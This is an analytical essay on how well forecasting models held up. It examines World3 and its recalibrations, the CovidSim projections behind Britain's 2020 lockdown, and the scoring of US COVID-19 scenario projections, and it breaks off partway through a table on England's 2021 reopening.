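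In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington wrote that no other model came to mind that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead. The comparison doesn't fully support that praise, because it used the 2004 version of World3, which the modellers had recalibrated on data up to 1990. The 1972 version did forecast several decades ahead, but it fitted the data less closely. Even in the 2004 version, food per person fell in all four scenarios over the last five years of data, while in reality it rose. Herrington points out that the percentage errors look large partly because food supply changed little, but that doesn't explain why the model got the direction wrong.

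### The trouble with measuring pollution and resources

The two variables that cause collapse in World3 are also the hardest to compare with data. Nobody knows how much of the Earth's resources people will ever be able to extract. Turner assumed that minerals would never run short and looked only at energy, using a low estimate of 60,000 exajoules, which leaves out most coal, and a high one of 150,000. By 2000, 76 percent remained on the low estimate and 91 percent on the high one, a range wide enough to include all three scenarios or come close to them. Turner extended the trend for the low estimate and found that extraction would begin to take noticeably more capital in about 2030. At the same average rate of use, the high estimate would delay this until after the model's run ends in 2100.

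Turner used carbon dioxide in the air as the measure of pollution. World3 sets pollution to zero in 1900, so Turner subtracted the 1900 concentration, about 300 parts per million, and found that the remainder grew 2.7-fold between 1970 and 2000. The standard run was 15 percent higher. But by 1900 people had been adding carbon dioxide for more than a century. Measured from the pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million, the excess only about doubled, from roughly 46 to 90 parts per million, and the standard run would be nearly 60 percent too high.

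Herrington used both carbon dioxide and discarded plastic as measures of pollution. Pollution in the 2004 version of business as usual was 64 percent too high judged by carbon dioxide and 20 percent too low judged by plastic, so such a comparison is little help in judging whether the model is right.

Even if World3 predicted the amount of pollution perfectly, its assumptions about the effects of pollution would remain untested. In the model, pollution has to reach 40 times its 1970 level to cut life expectancy by 10 percent. On Turner's carbon dioxide measure, that would mean more than 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's concentration. Branderhorst thinks the model badly understates the harm from climate change, and that warming would cause a crisis at much lower levels. If so, pollution could limit growth sooner than World3 suggests, and through a different mechanism.

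### Refitting the model by computer

Other researchers have adjusted World3 to newer data instead of testing its old output. Pasqualino and colleagues did this in 2015, starting from the "business as usual 2" scenario. According to Herrington, their results indicated that society had invested more in services, food productivity and cutting pollution than that scenario assumes. They did not run their version into the future, so it provides no evidence about whether a collapse is coming.

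In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) ran their recalibrated version of World3 forward. To recalibrate it, they selected 35 parameters and had a computer try a range of values for each, keep the change that most reduced the overall error, and repeat. The error measured the gap between the model and eight data series covering up to fifty years. For five of these, including industrial output, food and pollution, they compared yearly growth rates because the model and the data used different units.

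The search reduced the overall error by 18 percent compared with business as usual. Five series fitted better, but food, resources and human welfare fitted worse. The refitted model still showed a collapse caused by scarce resources. Food production and population peaked higher and a few years later. Pollution peaked about 50 years later, though Nebel and colleagues describe that peak as higher in one part of the paper and lower in another. They also report that industrial output peaked higher but slightly earlier, which doesn't fit their summary that most peaks came later.

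These are some of the parameters that moved most, together with the initial stock of resources:

| Parameter | Default, as printed | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution appears in the environment | 20 years | 116 years |
| Time to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Delay before health services take effect | 20 years | 38 years |
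| Time to perceive a food shortage | 2 years | 0.6 years |
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 75% | 102% |
| Initial resources | 1.0 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |

The largest change seems to come from a mistaken default of two years for the lifetime of industrial capital. With that lifetime, half of the capital would wear out each year. Industry produces at most about a third of the value of its capital each year, so it would shrink from the start even if it reinvested all its output. In the business-as-usual run that Nebel and colleagues plot, it grows for about a century. They may have copied the wrong value, since two years is the default lifetime of agricultural inputs in Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Agr_Inp*. Compared with the usual default of 14 years, the search lengthened the lifetime of industrial capital by only 9 percent.

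Some of the other values are implausible or impossible, such as a labour force that includes 102 percent of the people of working age. Nebel and colleagues suggest that the late pollution peak may result from using carbon dioxide to stand for all pollution. The search seems to have distorted the parameters to match imperfect data, so the new values are poor evidence of how the world has changed. Nebel and colleagues also used all the data for fitting, so nobody can tell from the result whether the refitted model forecasts any better.

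The search did not determine the amount of resources either, because its estimate depended on the starting value. When the search started from the business-as-usual amount, the estimate ended slightly below that. When it started from twice that amount, the estimate ended between the two and the fit was slightly better. All the runs ended in overshoot and collapse, which Nebel and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But every run used the same equations, so varying the parameters could not reveal a structural error.

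### Has the collapse begun?

Nebel and colleagues date the collapse to between 2024 and 2030, although they warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable. World3's original authors had avoided giving such dates. Nebel and colleagues cite a fall in human welfare from 2019, a rise in the death rate in 2020 and a fall in the education index from 2021 as signs that the downturn had begun. The COVID-19 pandemic is a more obvious explanation for most of this, and they acknowledge that World3 can't reproduce such short-term events. Growth in industrial production had slowed in their data, but they saw no turning point yet.

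About two years later, a blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, added world vehicle production to their graph. The refitted model implied a significant slump by 2025, but vehicle production did not follow the model's curve for industrial output. Vehicles are only one industry, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the broader industrial data from the late 2010s. Population data can't settle the question yet, because population is still growing and the 2004 version of business as usual has it peaking only in about 2030.

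Changing a model's structure can change the outlook more than refitting it does. World3 averages rich and poor together, so it can't represent hunger that grows while average food supply rises. Earth4All, a newer system dynamics model, has separate regions and a measure of social tension. Nebel and colleagues note that work with Earth4All no longer focuses on sharp declines, and that in its pessimistic scenario well-being falls over time as climate damage and social tensions grow. Randers made a forecast with a different model in 2012. As Herrington describes it, consumption and economic output stagnate around mid-century and then decline, without a collapse.

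## Was the epidemic model behind Britain's first lockdown right?

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) used CovidSim, an agent-based model of epidemics, to compare ways of slowing COVID-19. Imperial College London published the report on 16 March 2020, and Britain locked down a week later, on 23 March. The report's main conclusion, that milder measures would leave hospitals overwhelmed, has held up. But its projections of deaths under strict measures were much too low, and the model could not show whether the government had to order people to stay at home.

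The model's part in the decision is easy to overstate. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the report did not model a lockdown. Its strictest package was closer to the advice and school closures that the government announced between 16 and 20 March. Ferguson also recalls that when he asked health service officials on 13 March, they told him hospitals could not cope under any of the milder scenarios then under discussion. New hospital data then showed that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than the figures of 11 March had suggested. The officials' answer and the new data both pushed the government towards stricter measures, although the milder scenarios also came from models, including CovidSim.

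### How CovidSim works

CovidSim divides Great Britain into squares one kilometre across and fills them with simulated people, following census data on age and household size. It gives each person a household and, depending on age, a place at a school, university or workplace within a realistic travelling distance. Infectious people can pass the virus to others in the same household, school or workplace, or to people they meet at random in the community, who usually live nearby. Roughly a third of transmission happens at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the community.

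The modellers had to estimate or assume every property of the disease. Ferguson and colleagues estimated from the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan that each case infects 2.4 others when nobody is immune. They also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6 for this number, which epidemiologists call R0. They assumed that 4.4 percent of infected people need a hospital bed, that 30 percent of those need critical care, and that half of critical care patients die. In the model, 0.9 percent of all infected people die, ranging from 0.002 percent of children under ten to 9.3 percent of people over 80. The team then chose the start date of the simulated epidemic so that its deaths matched those reported by 14 March.

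CovidSim represents a policy as a change in how often people meet. Social distancing by the whole population, for example, cuts contacts by 75 percent in the community and 25 percent at work, but raises them by 25 percent at home. Household quarantine doubles contacts at home, and only half of households comply. These figures are assumptions. The model calculates their consequences but does not predict whether people will behave this way.

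### What it projected

Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves R above 1, so the virus spreads until enough people are immune. Suppression brings R below 1 and has to continue, at least on and off, until there is a vaccine. In the suppression runs, social distancing and school closures begin when the weekly number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care passes a threshold, and stop when the number falls to a quarter of the threshold. The table shows results for an R0 of 2.4. The ranges come from varying the threshold between 60 and 400 patients a week.

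| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for critical care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | over 30 times capacity |
| Best mitigation: case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 | at least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression for two years, schools open | 85,000–98,000 | about twice capacity |
| Suppression for two years, schools closed when needed | 8,700–39,000 | within capacity |

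The first row describes a situation that Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely, so Britain's actual death toll cannot refute it. The rough size of the projected death toll hardly depends on the model. If a disease kills about 1 percent of the people it infects and nobody is immune, an epidemic among nearly 70 million people will kill several hundred thousand. Ferguson says a simpler compartmental model later gave almost identical results for the UK. He also points out that deaths in the model are proportional to the fatality rate, and argues that mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals even at 0.3 percent.

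Steven Riley, a colleague at Imperial, made a different projection that same month. He assumed that frightened people would cut their contacts without being ordered to, which would stretch the epidemic out to as much as 18 months, and that the disease would become four to five times as deadly once hospitals were full. He projected between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson thinks later epidemics do not support such a long timeline. Bulgaria, for example, had largely lifted its measures by the autumn of 2020 and did little to bring them back. In November and December, 0.25 percent of its population died, and a wave of the Alpha variant killed another 0.2 percent the next spring. The same combined share of Great Britain's population would be about 290,000 people. Bulgaria's population and hospitals differ from Britain's, but its experience makes a British toll in the hundreds of thousands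 plausible.

### An independent rerun, and a puzzle about schools

Imperial did not release the original code, but worked with Microsoft and GitHub to produce a public version. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, ran that version at the University of Edinburgh and got essentially the same results as Report 9. Chance changed total simulated deaths by around 5 percent from run to run and moved the peak by about five days. The match helps to confirm that the program works as intended, but it does not show that the model represents the real epidemic accurately.

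Rice and colleagues also compared the model with actual deaths. It tracked the first wave well with an R0 between 3 and 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. They conclude that it would have produced a good forecast if the modellers had known the right R0. However, they chose these settings after seeing the deaths, and they acknowledge that the model might also have fitted the data if they had changed other settings instead. The fit is therefore weak evidence about the effects of policies.

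Their most surprising finding was already in the tables of Report 9. Closing schools and universities on top of the best mitigation package raised the number of deaths. Yet in the suppression runs, closing them cut deaths by about nine-tenths. These are the projected deaths in each case for an R0 of 2.4:

| Other measures | Schools open | Schools closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation for three months: case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | about 260,000 | about 360,000 |
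| Suppression for two years: case isolation, household quarantine, and distancing for everyone when intensive care cases pass 60 a week | 85,000 | 8,700 |

Rice and colleagues explain the first row. With schools open, the virus spreads mostly among younger people while the over-70s keep their distance, and many of the young become immune. Closing schools prevents much of this spread. When they reopen, a second wave runs through the young. It is still going when the over-70s stop distancing, and a third, deadlier wave follows. The team also checked whether the extra deaths could be explained by children at home infecting older relatives, and found that this made little difference.

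They concluded that a broad lockdown would relieve intensive care at the cost of more deaths in the long run. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that the main measures end after 91 days and never return, and that there is no vaccine. Under those assumptions, most people eventually catch the virus, and a policy can save lives only by changing who catches it. In reality, England went back into lockdown in November 2020 and again that winter, and was vaccinating people by January 2021, so postponing infections until people could be vaccinated may have prevented deaths.

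Rice and colleagues were right that the virus would return. More than two-thirds of the COVID-19 deaths the UK reported before April 2021 came after 1 September 2020. But the same simulator could lead planners trying to save lives to opposite decisions about schools. A planner who read only the main result would have kept them open, while one who read the suppression runs would have closed them. The choice depends on whether a future government would be willing to bring the measures back, which is a political question.

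Both rows also rest on the assumption that children were no less likely than adults to catch the virus. Report 9 assumed this because there were no data. Ferguson now says the assumption was wrong for children under 14 in the first wave, and that the model probably overestimated the effect of closing schools, especially primary schools.

### Six thousand runs

In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) studied how much the projections depend on numbers that nobody knows exactly. They counted 940 parameters in CovidSim's input files, many of which, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the runs. With advice from the Imperial team, they picked 60, then narrowed these to 19 after exploratory runs. They gave each one a plausible range and treated every value within it as equally likely.

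Testing every combination of just three values per parameter would take more than a billion runs. Edeling and colleagues instead used a method that starts with one value for each parameter and adds more only where they change the result. They therefore needed only 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios included all four measures in the suppression package, but the second had a higher R0 and a longer delay before the measures began.

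| | Early action | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that start distancing and closures | 60 | 400 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that end them | 15 | 300 |
| Average spread of the inputs (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average spread of projected deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Amplification | 3.13 | 1.99 |
| Share of variance due to three parameters | about 50% | about 67% |

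So the model roughly tripled the uncertainty in its inputs in one scenario and doubled it in the other. Exponential growth magnifies small differences, so this counts less against the model than it might seem to. An epidemic that doubles every four days will be four times as large after 40 days as one that doubles every five. The amplification is greater with early action partly because the average number of deaths is lower, so the same spread is larger relative to the average.

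The three parameters that mattered most were how far distancing reduces contacts, how long people with symptoms wait before isolating, and how long an infected person takes to become infectious. The first two describe how people respond to a policy, so more laboratory work on the virus would not have estimated them more precisely.

Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths for early action. The average across the new runs was almost twice as high, and a few unlikely combinations of settings gave five or six times as many. The original figure was near the bottom of the middle 68 percent of results. For late action, deaths reached 50,000 after about 600 days under the standard settings, but in under 200 days under other reasonable settings. Edeling and colleagues argue that governments should see such ranges rather than a single number. This seems right, particularly where a policy has to keep demand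 below a fixed number of hospital beds.

The real epidemic fell outside even these wide ranges. Actual deaths were far above the projections for early action. The late-action runs came closer, but their epidemic also took off too slowly. Varying the 19 parameters could not fix this, because each scenario held R0 and the thresholds constant and kept the original start of the epidemic. Edeling and colleagues did another set of runs with thresholds estimated from data and got similar results.

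They add that Report 9 never claimed its figures would match the deaths of the following months. Its main messages were that governments would need to combine several measures and that doing nothing would be disastrous. That is a fair defence, but it also means the report's suppression figures were a poor guide to how many people would die.

Ferguson gives several reasons for the shortfall. The virus spread faster than the team expected, with an R0 closer to 2.8 or 3. The epidemic was also further along than the team expected. By 22 March, it had passed the highest threshold in the report, so Britain acted later than in any of the suppression runs. And many people died in care homes, which CovidSim did not represent until May. The first two are errors in the scenario, and the omission of care homes is a structural error.

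The faster spread also mattered for the choice of policy. Report 9 had suggested that distancing and case isolation might be enough if the government added either household quarantine or school closures. Ferguson says that with the higher R0, only all four measures together could be expected to bring R below 1.

### What happens when people differ

A different criticism is that the models projected too many deaths for an uncontrolled epidemic. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that the models behind British policy largely left out differences in how easily people catch the virus. People who are very susceptible, or who meet many others, tend to catch it first. Those who remain are harder to infect, so the epidemic slows sooner than it would if everyone were identical.

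The effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a person's risk of infection is proportional to a number α, which averages 1 across the population and has variance v. Let q measure how much infection has been around so far. Then the share of people with a given α who have escaped is e^(−αq), which falls fastest where α is high. If α follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities that vary widely, the share of the whole population that has escaped is

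S = (1 + vq)^(−1/v).

The average α among these people is 1/(1 + vq), which equals S^v. New infections depend on how many people are left and how susceptible they are, so their number is proportional to S × S^v. Wood and colleagues write this as S^λ, where λ = 1 + v. When everyone is alike, λ is 1. If the number of contacts varies instead, λ = 1 + 2v, because sociable people catch the virus more easily and pass it on to more people.

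For each small increase in the share of people who have had the disease and recovered, S falls by R0 × S^λ times that amount. Adding up these falls over the whole epidemic gives the final share infected, x:

x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1) R0 x]^(−1/(λ − 1)).

As λ approaches 1, this becomes the standard formula x = 1 − e^(−R0 x). The table lists solutions for an R0 of 2.5 and the share infected when the epidemic starts to shrink.

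| | λ | Infected when the epidemic starts to shrink | Infected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 1 | 60% | 89% |
| Contacts vary only with age | 1.2 | 53% | 82% |
| Estimate for England and Scotland | 2.9 | 27% | 45% |

The last estimate comes from Gomes and colleagues. Wood and colleagues cite it along with estimates above 4 for several American cities. They put λ at about 1.2 for the models used to advise the British government. CovidSim's results are consistent with that value. With an R0 of 2.4 and a λ of 1.2, the formula gives 80 percent infected, and Report 9 projected 81 percent.

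CovidSim did include one large difference between people, in how infectious they are once they have the virus. Ferguson mentions this as an advantage over simpler models. But it does not answer the criticism, because if highly infectious people are no more likely than others to catch the virus, they do not tend to be infected earlier, and the variation does not change the epidemic's final size.

If λ was 2.9, an uncontrolled epidemic would have killed roughly 280,000 people instead of 510,000, assuming the same mix of ages among the infected. The true figure may lie between the two. A researcher who infers λ from the course of the epidemic can mistake anything else that slows the spread early, such as people choosing to stay at home, for a high λ. The first wave also does not permanently remove the most exposed people, because someone who met few others in March may meet many in September.

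Even allowing for this, a rough calculation suggests that mitigation would still have overwhelmed hospitals, but by much less than the report suggested. In the simplest version of the model with an R0 of 2.4, raising λ from 1.2 to 2.9 cuts the share of people who are infectious at the peak from 19 percent to 9 percent. A similar cut would reduce the demand for critical care under the best mitigation from eight times capacity to about four. Ferguson also reports that about 3 percent of infected people needed hospital care in the first wave, rather than 4.4 percent, which would bring demand below three times capacity. Patients also spent less time in intensive care than the team had assumed, which would lower demand further, although the higher R0 would raise it.

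Differences between people also cannot explain why the first wave ended. Rice and colleagues estimated that between 5 and 10 percent of the population had caught the virus by June. Even if 10 percent had caught it and λ was 2.9, immunity would have lowered R only from 3 to about 2.2. The rest of the fall in R must have come mainly from people meeting less often.

### Did it take a lockdown?

Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns reduce infections, but doubt that they were needed to make infections start falling. Governments impose a lockdown as a last resort while cases or deaths are still rising, and every wave falls eventually. Cases and deaths would therefore rise before a lockdown and fall after it whether or not the lockdown caused the fall. Deaths also follow infections by several weeks, so rising deaths do not show that earlier measures have failed.

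Researchers have to work backwards from deaths to find when infections peaked. To calculate the expected deaths on a given day, they multiply the number of fatal infections on each earlier day by the probability that death follows after exactly that delay, then add up the results. Wood looked for the smooth curve of infections that best explained British deaths, and found that infections peaked well before the lockdown on 23 March. Flaxman and colleagues used almost the same delays but found that infections surged until the lockdown. According to Wood and colleagues, the results differ because Flaxman's model held R constant throughout the lockdown. In reality R would have dipped sharply as infected people ran out of relatives to infect, then risen again as a growing share of infections occurred among key workers.

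This is a good reason to doubt that Britain needed a legal order to bring R below 1, but the order may still have helped by pushing R lower. Ferguson says R fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 during the first lockdown. The lower R is, the faster infections fall and the fewer people die.

Sweden is the usual example of a country that managed without a lockdown. Critics say Imperial's models predicted disaster there, and often cite a study of Sweden by a group at Uppsala University. Ferguson replies that the Uppsala group wrote its own model and used neither CovidSim's code nor its parameter files. The two models share a general design, with households, schools and workplaces, but so do several other models of the pandemic. Sweden's results therefore can't test CovidSim directly, although they may test the design.

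Critics also cite a later Imperial report, which used a simpler model and estimated 42,000 deaths in Sweden. Far fewer people died in Sweden's first wave. Ferguson says the estimate was for mitigation, whereas Sweden achieved suppression. Sweden's government banned gatherings of more than 50 people and moved secondary schools online, but mostly relied on recommendations. Swedes cut their contacts almost as much as Danes did under compulsory rules, though R took longer to fall below 1 in Sweden and did not fall as far. Brazil, which also had no national lockdown, did not achieve suppression until the autumn of 2020.

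This defends the model's account of how the virus spreads, but if "mitigation" and "suppression" are names for how much people reduce their contacts, a government can't tell in advance which of them a given policy will produce. Ferguson accepts that epidemiology cannot readily settle whether a voluntary approach would have worked in Britain. A planner choosing between advice and a legal order needs to know how much each would reduce contacts, and CovidSim takes that reduction as an input.

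The planner would also need to know the costs, which Report 9 warned would be enormous but did not estimate. Wood and colleagues offer a rough estimate. If the measures saved 300,000 people with ten years left to live, and cost £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output, each year of life cost over £300,000. The health service normally pays up to about £30,000 for a drug that adds a year of life. The 300,000 comes from subtracting recorded deaths from the half million that Report 9 projected without measures, so the doubts about that projection apply to this estimate too. The estimate also attributes the whole economic loss to the measures, although an uncontrolled epidemic would have caused some of it. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that a simulation of deaths from one disease could not settle the choice.

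### Would locking down a week earlier have saved 23,000 lives?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that the lockdown of 23 March should have come a week earlier, and rejects the view that it was a mistake. In England alone, an earlier lockdown would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020, a cut of 48 percent according to the BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. These figures imply about 48,000 deaths in England during the first wave. Report 9's worst case for its strictest package was the same number of deaths, but for the whole of Great Britain over two years.

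The estimate comes from SirCovid, a compartmental model that Imperial built to follow the epidemic in real time. Unlike CovidSim in March, it includes care homes and was fitted to many kinds of data, including hospital admissions and antibody surveys. The researchers reran the model with the lockdown moved from 23 to 16 March. The basic logic is sound, because if infections double every four days, a week's delay multiplies them by about 3.4, so acting a week earlier might cut deaths by as much as 70 percent.

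The exact number is much less certain. Medical Xpress (2020) reported what appears to be an early version of the same analysis, in which the earlier lockdown cut deaths in the first wave from 36,700 to 15,700. The 95 percent interval for the second figure was 8,900 to 26,800, so the earlier lockdown could have avoided between about 10,000 and 28,000 deaths. It is also unclear which period the 48 percent covers. Ferguson gives the same percentage, but for deaths up to the end of November, and explains that the cut was not larger because the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster. That explanation cannot apply to a count that stops on 1 July.

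In early 2026, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact, as GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports. The head of the statistics regulator also raised the matter. Replying for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that it "did not sufficiently express this uncertainty", but maintained that acting earlier would have saved many thousands of lives.

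Connah's letter also reports that Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the analysis accounted for the voluntary restrictions in the week before the lockdown, which the published paper had not made clear. If the researchers moved those restrictions a week earlier too, the 23,000 is the effect of bringing forward everything the government did that month. The effect of the legal order alone would be smaller, and smaller still if Wood is right that infections were already falling when the order came.

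## How can a projection be checked when its assumptions did not come true?

Suppose modellers project 1,000 hospital admissions a week if 80 percent of people get vaccinated, but the actual number is 1,400. If 80 percent did get vaccinated, the model was wrong. If only 60 percent did, the model may still have been right about what would have happened at 80 percent. Even a projection that matches the actual number doesn't show that the model was right, because errors in the model and the assumption can cancel out.

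*What Lessons Can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* argues that modellers typically projected what would happen without new policies, so their warnings became "non-falsifiable" once governments adopted those policies. This criticism is fair for Report 9's projection of half a million deaths without any measures. But modellers also projected the epidemic under conditions close to those that followed, and researchers can check those projections if they first separate errors in the scenario from errors in the model.

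### Scoring the assumptions first

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, formed in December 2020, asked several teams to project the course of the epidemic under the same scenarios. It ran 16 rounds up to November 2022 and published all but two, a practice round and one that the Omicron variant made obsolete before its release. Four to nine teams took part in each round, projecting weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertainty, such as high and low vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as a more and a less transmissible variant.

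Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored these assumptions before scoring the models. They checked whether the actual value fell between the two assumed levels, for example whether vaccine coverage ended up between 70 and 80 percent. This was true for 14 of the 19 uncertainties they could check. They could not check the assumptions about restrictions such as distancing rules, because they did not find detailed enough data on how well the rules worked and how far people complied. This is a serious gap for a planner because governments control the restrictions.

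The researchers then discarded every week after an unforeseen variant began causing more than half of the country's infections, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. Such variants disrupted half of the published rounds. They became dominant an average of 22 weeks into the projection, with a median of 16. The assumptions were also about five weeks old by the time the Hub published the results, so a planner could rely on a scenario for only a few months.

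For the remaining weeks, Howerton and colleagues kept whichever scenario had come closest to reality. That left 292 weeks with usable data, and the models were scored only on these. In 173 of them, the data did not show which of two scenarios was closer, so both counted equally. Even the closest of four scenarios may still differ from what happened, so the method reduces the error that comes from the scenario's assumptions but does not remove it.

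### Two ways to score an uncertain projection

The teams gave ranges as well as single numbers. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges, so good 95 percent intervals should contain about 95 percent of outcomes. Coverage alone is not enough to judge a model, because a model could reach full coverage by always projecting between zero and a billion cases.

The weighted interval score also penalises wide ranges. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to calculate it for a forecast with a median m and K intervals. If the outcome is y, the score is

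[½ |y − m| + the sum over all intervals of (α/2 × width + miss)] / (K + ½).

Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside an interval (0.05 for a 95 percent interval), and "miss" is how far outside the interval the outcome falls, or zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better. If a forecast has no intervals, the score is the distance between its median and the outcome.

The table applies this to two imaginary models of weekly hospital admissions.

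| | Confident model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 100 |
| 50 percent interval | 90–110 | 70–130 |
| 95 percent interval | 80–120 | 40–160 |
| Score if there are 105 admissions | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| Score if there are 150 admissions | 40.4 | 25.2 |

With 150 admissions, the confident model's score is (25 + 5 + 40 + 1 + 30) / 2.5. The 25 comes from the median, the 5 and 1 from the widths of the intervals, and the 40 and 30 from the misses. The confident model scores better than the other model when the outcome is near the median, but much worse otherwise. The Hub's version of the score uses 11 intervals.

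The weighted interval score also rewards a forecast for being close to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with an average of 60 and a slightly narrower one with an average of 80, when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the exact outcome, and it ranks the first forecast higher. The weighted interval score, for which lower is better, ranks the second higher, with 88.9 against 105.3 according to the *Correction* that Bracher, Ray and colleagues published in 2022. If the numbers were hospital beds, the second forecast would have been more useful, since its pessimistic estimate was 128 beds and the other's was 118. However, the weighted interval score treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, whereas a hospital would usually rather have too many beds than too few.

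### How well the projections did

The Hub combined the teams' projections into one. The table shows its results for the weeks when a scenario stayed close to reality. In the last two rows, a figure below 1 means the combined projection scored better than the alternative.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the combined 95 percent interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
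| Median coverage of single models' 95 percent intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Score relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

A 95 percent interval should miss about one outcome in twenty. The intervals from a typical single model missed more than half of the outcomes, and those from the combined projection missed about one in five. Howerton and colleagues describe the combined projection's coverage as "near target levels", which seems too favorable.

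Overall, the combined projection scored much better than the assumption that the epidemic would stay at its current level, but in its worst round for projecting cases, its score was more than three times as bad. It scored worse than a separate set of forecasts made only four weeks ahead. Those forecasts had newer data for most of the period, but the projections also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best scenario in hindsight.

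The projections were worst at predicting new waves. They were right about whether the epidemic was growing, flat or shrinking 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. When it was growing, they were right only 24 percent of the time. The four-week forecasts were also right 43 percent of the time overall.

Scoring the assumptions separately helps explain individual failures. In the two rounds before the Delta wave, the scenarios' assumed range for Delta's transmissibility included most later estimates, yet the models got the timing and size of the wave wrong. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people changed their behaviour during the early-summer lull. Changing the assumed transmissibility would not have fixed these errors. In the two Omicron rounds,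 the assumed ranges all included what happened, and the projections beat the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. Early data from South Africa helped, and high immune escape and fairly stable behaviour made that wave easier to project.

A scenario that looks realistic can still spoil a particular model's projection, which makes it hard to separate the scenario's errors from the model's. *Agent-based modeling of the COVID-19 pandemic in Florida* describes one team's experience in the first Omicron round. The Hub's assumptions made the team's simulated Omicron less transmissible and more severe than in the team's own model, and the projected wave grew slowly. Changing some parameters of a calibrated model worsens its fit to the data, and the team found it hard to recalibrate before the deadline.

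If the method separated the two kinds of error perfectly and the models were well calibrated, projections would score best in the weeks and scenarios closest to reality. This was true in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections did as well or better under assumptions further from the truth, so some were accurate for reasons other than correct assumptions.

### Why it helped to keep the models' disagreements

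Two common ways to combine projections are the linear opinion pool and the Vincent average. The linear opinion pool averages the probabilities that the models give to each outcome, which keeps their disagreements. The Vincent average takes the mean of the models' values at each percentile, such as the median or the 95th, which mostly cancels the disagreements out. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two bell-shaped projections, one with a mean of 100 cases and a standard deviation of 10, and the other with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5.

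Both methods give a combined mean of 110. The variance of the linear pool is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, or 62.5 + 100 = 162.5. The Vincent average has a standard deviation of 7.5, so its variance is about 56. Its 95 percent interval runs from 95 to 125, while the pool's runs from about 84 to 128. The Vincent interval will contain only 67 percent of outcomes if the first model is right, and 83 percent if the second is right. The pool's interval will contain about 95 percent in both cases.

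The Vincent average can be better than the pool when every model is a noisy estimate of the same truth, because it averages the noise away while the pool is too wide. In a simulated outbreak, Howerton, Runge and colleagues had some models assume that immunity fades and others that it lasts. The pool's projections of total cases scored better in 84 percent of simulated futures, because the Vincent average had put one peak of its probability distribution between the totals that the two kinds of model expected, where few outcomes would fall. But for the height of the outbreak's first peak, which hardly depends on fading immunity, the Vincent average did slightly better overall. It scored better in 71 percent of futures when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

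The Hub's models made different assumptions about the disease, and most of them were overconfident, so both arguments favoured the pool. From the fourth round on, the Hub used a version of the pool that ignores the highest and lowest probability at each point, which limits the influence of outliers. This trimmed pool ranked first or second in 29 of 42 comparisons with the individual models, and it also beat the untrimmed pool and a version of the Vincent average. But pooling cannot add a possibility that every model left out, which may be why even the pool failed on Delta.

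### England's reopening

England lifted its third lockdown in steps between March and July 2021. Three academic groups gave the government projections of the consequences. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) compared the six sets of projections from their own group at Warwick with the data. They describe the comparison as qualitative and did not calculate scores.

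| Projection made in | Differences between the assumptions and reality | Actual hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| February | No Delta variant; people more cautious, vaccines more protective and vaccination slower than assumed | Well inside the 95 percent intervals in late 2021 |
| March | No Delta variant; people more cautious than assumed | Inside until late August |
| May | Delta spread; people more cautious than assumed | Mostly inside until September, but above the median |
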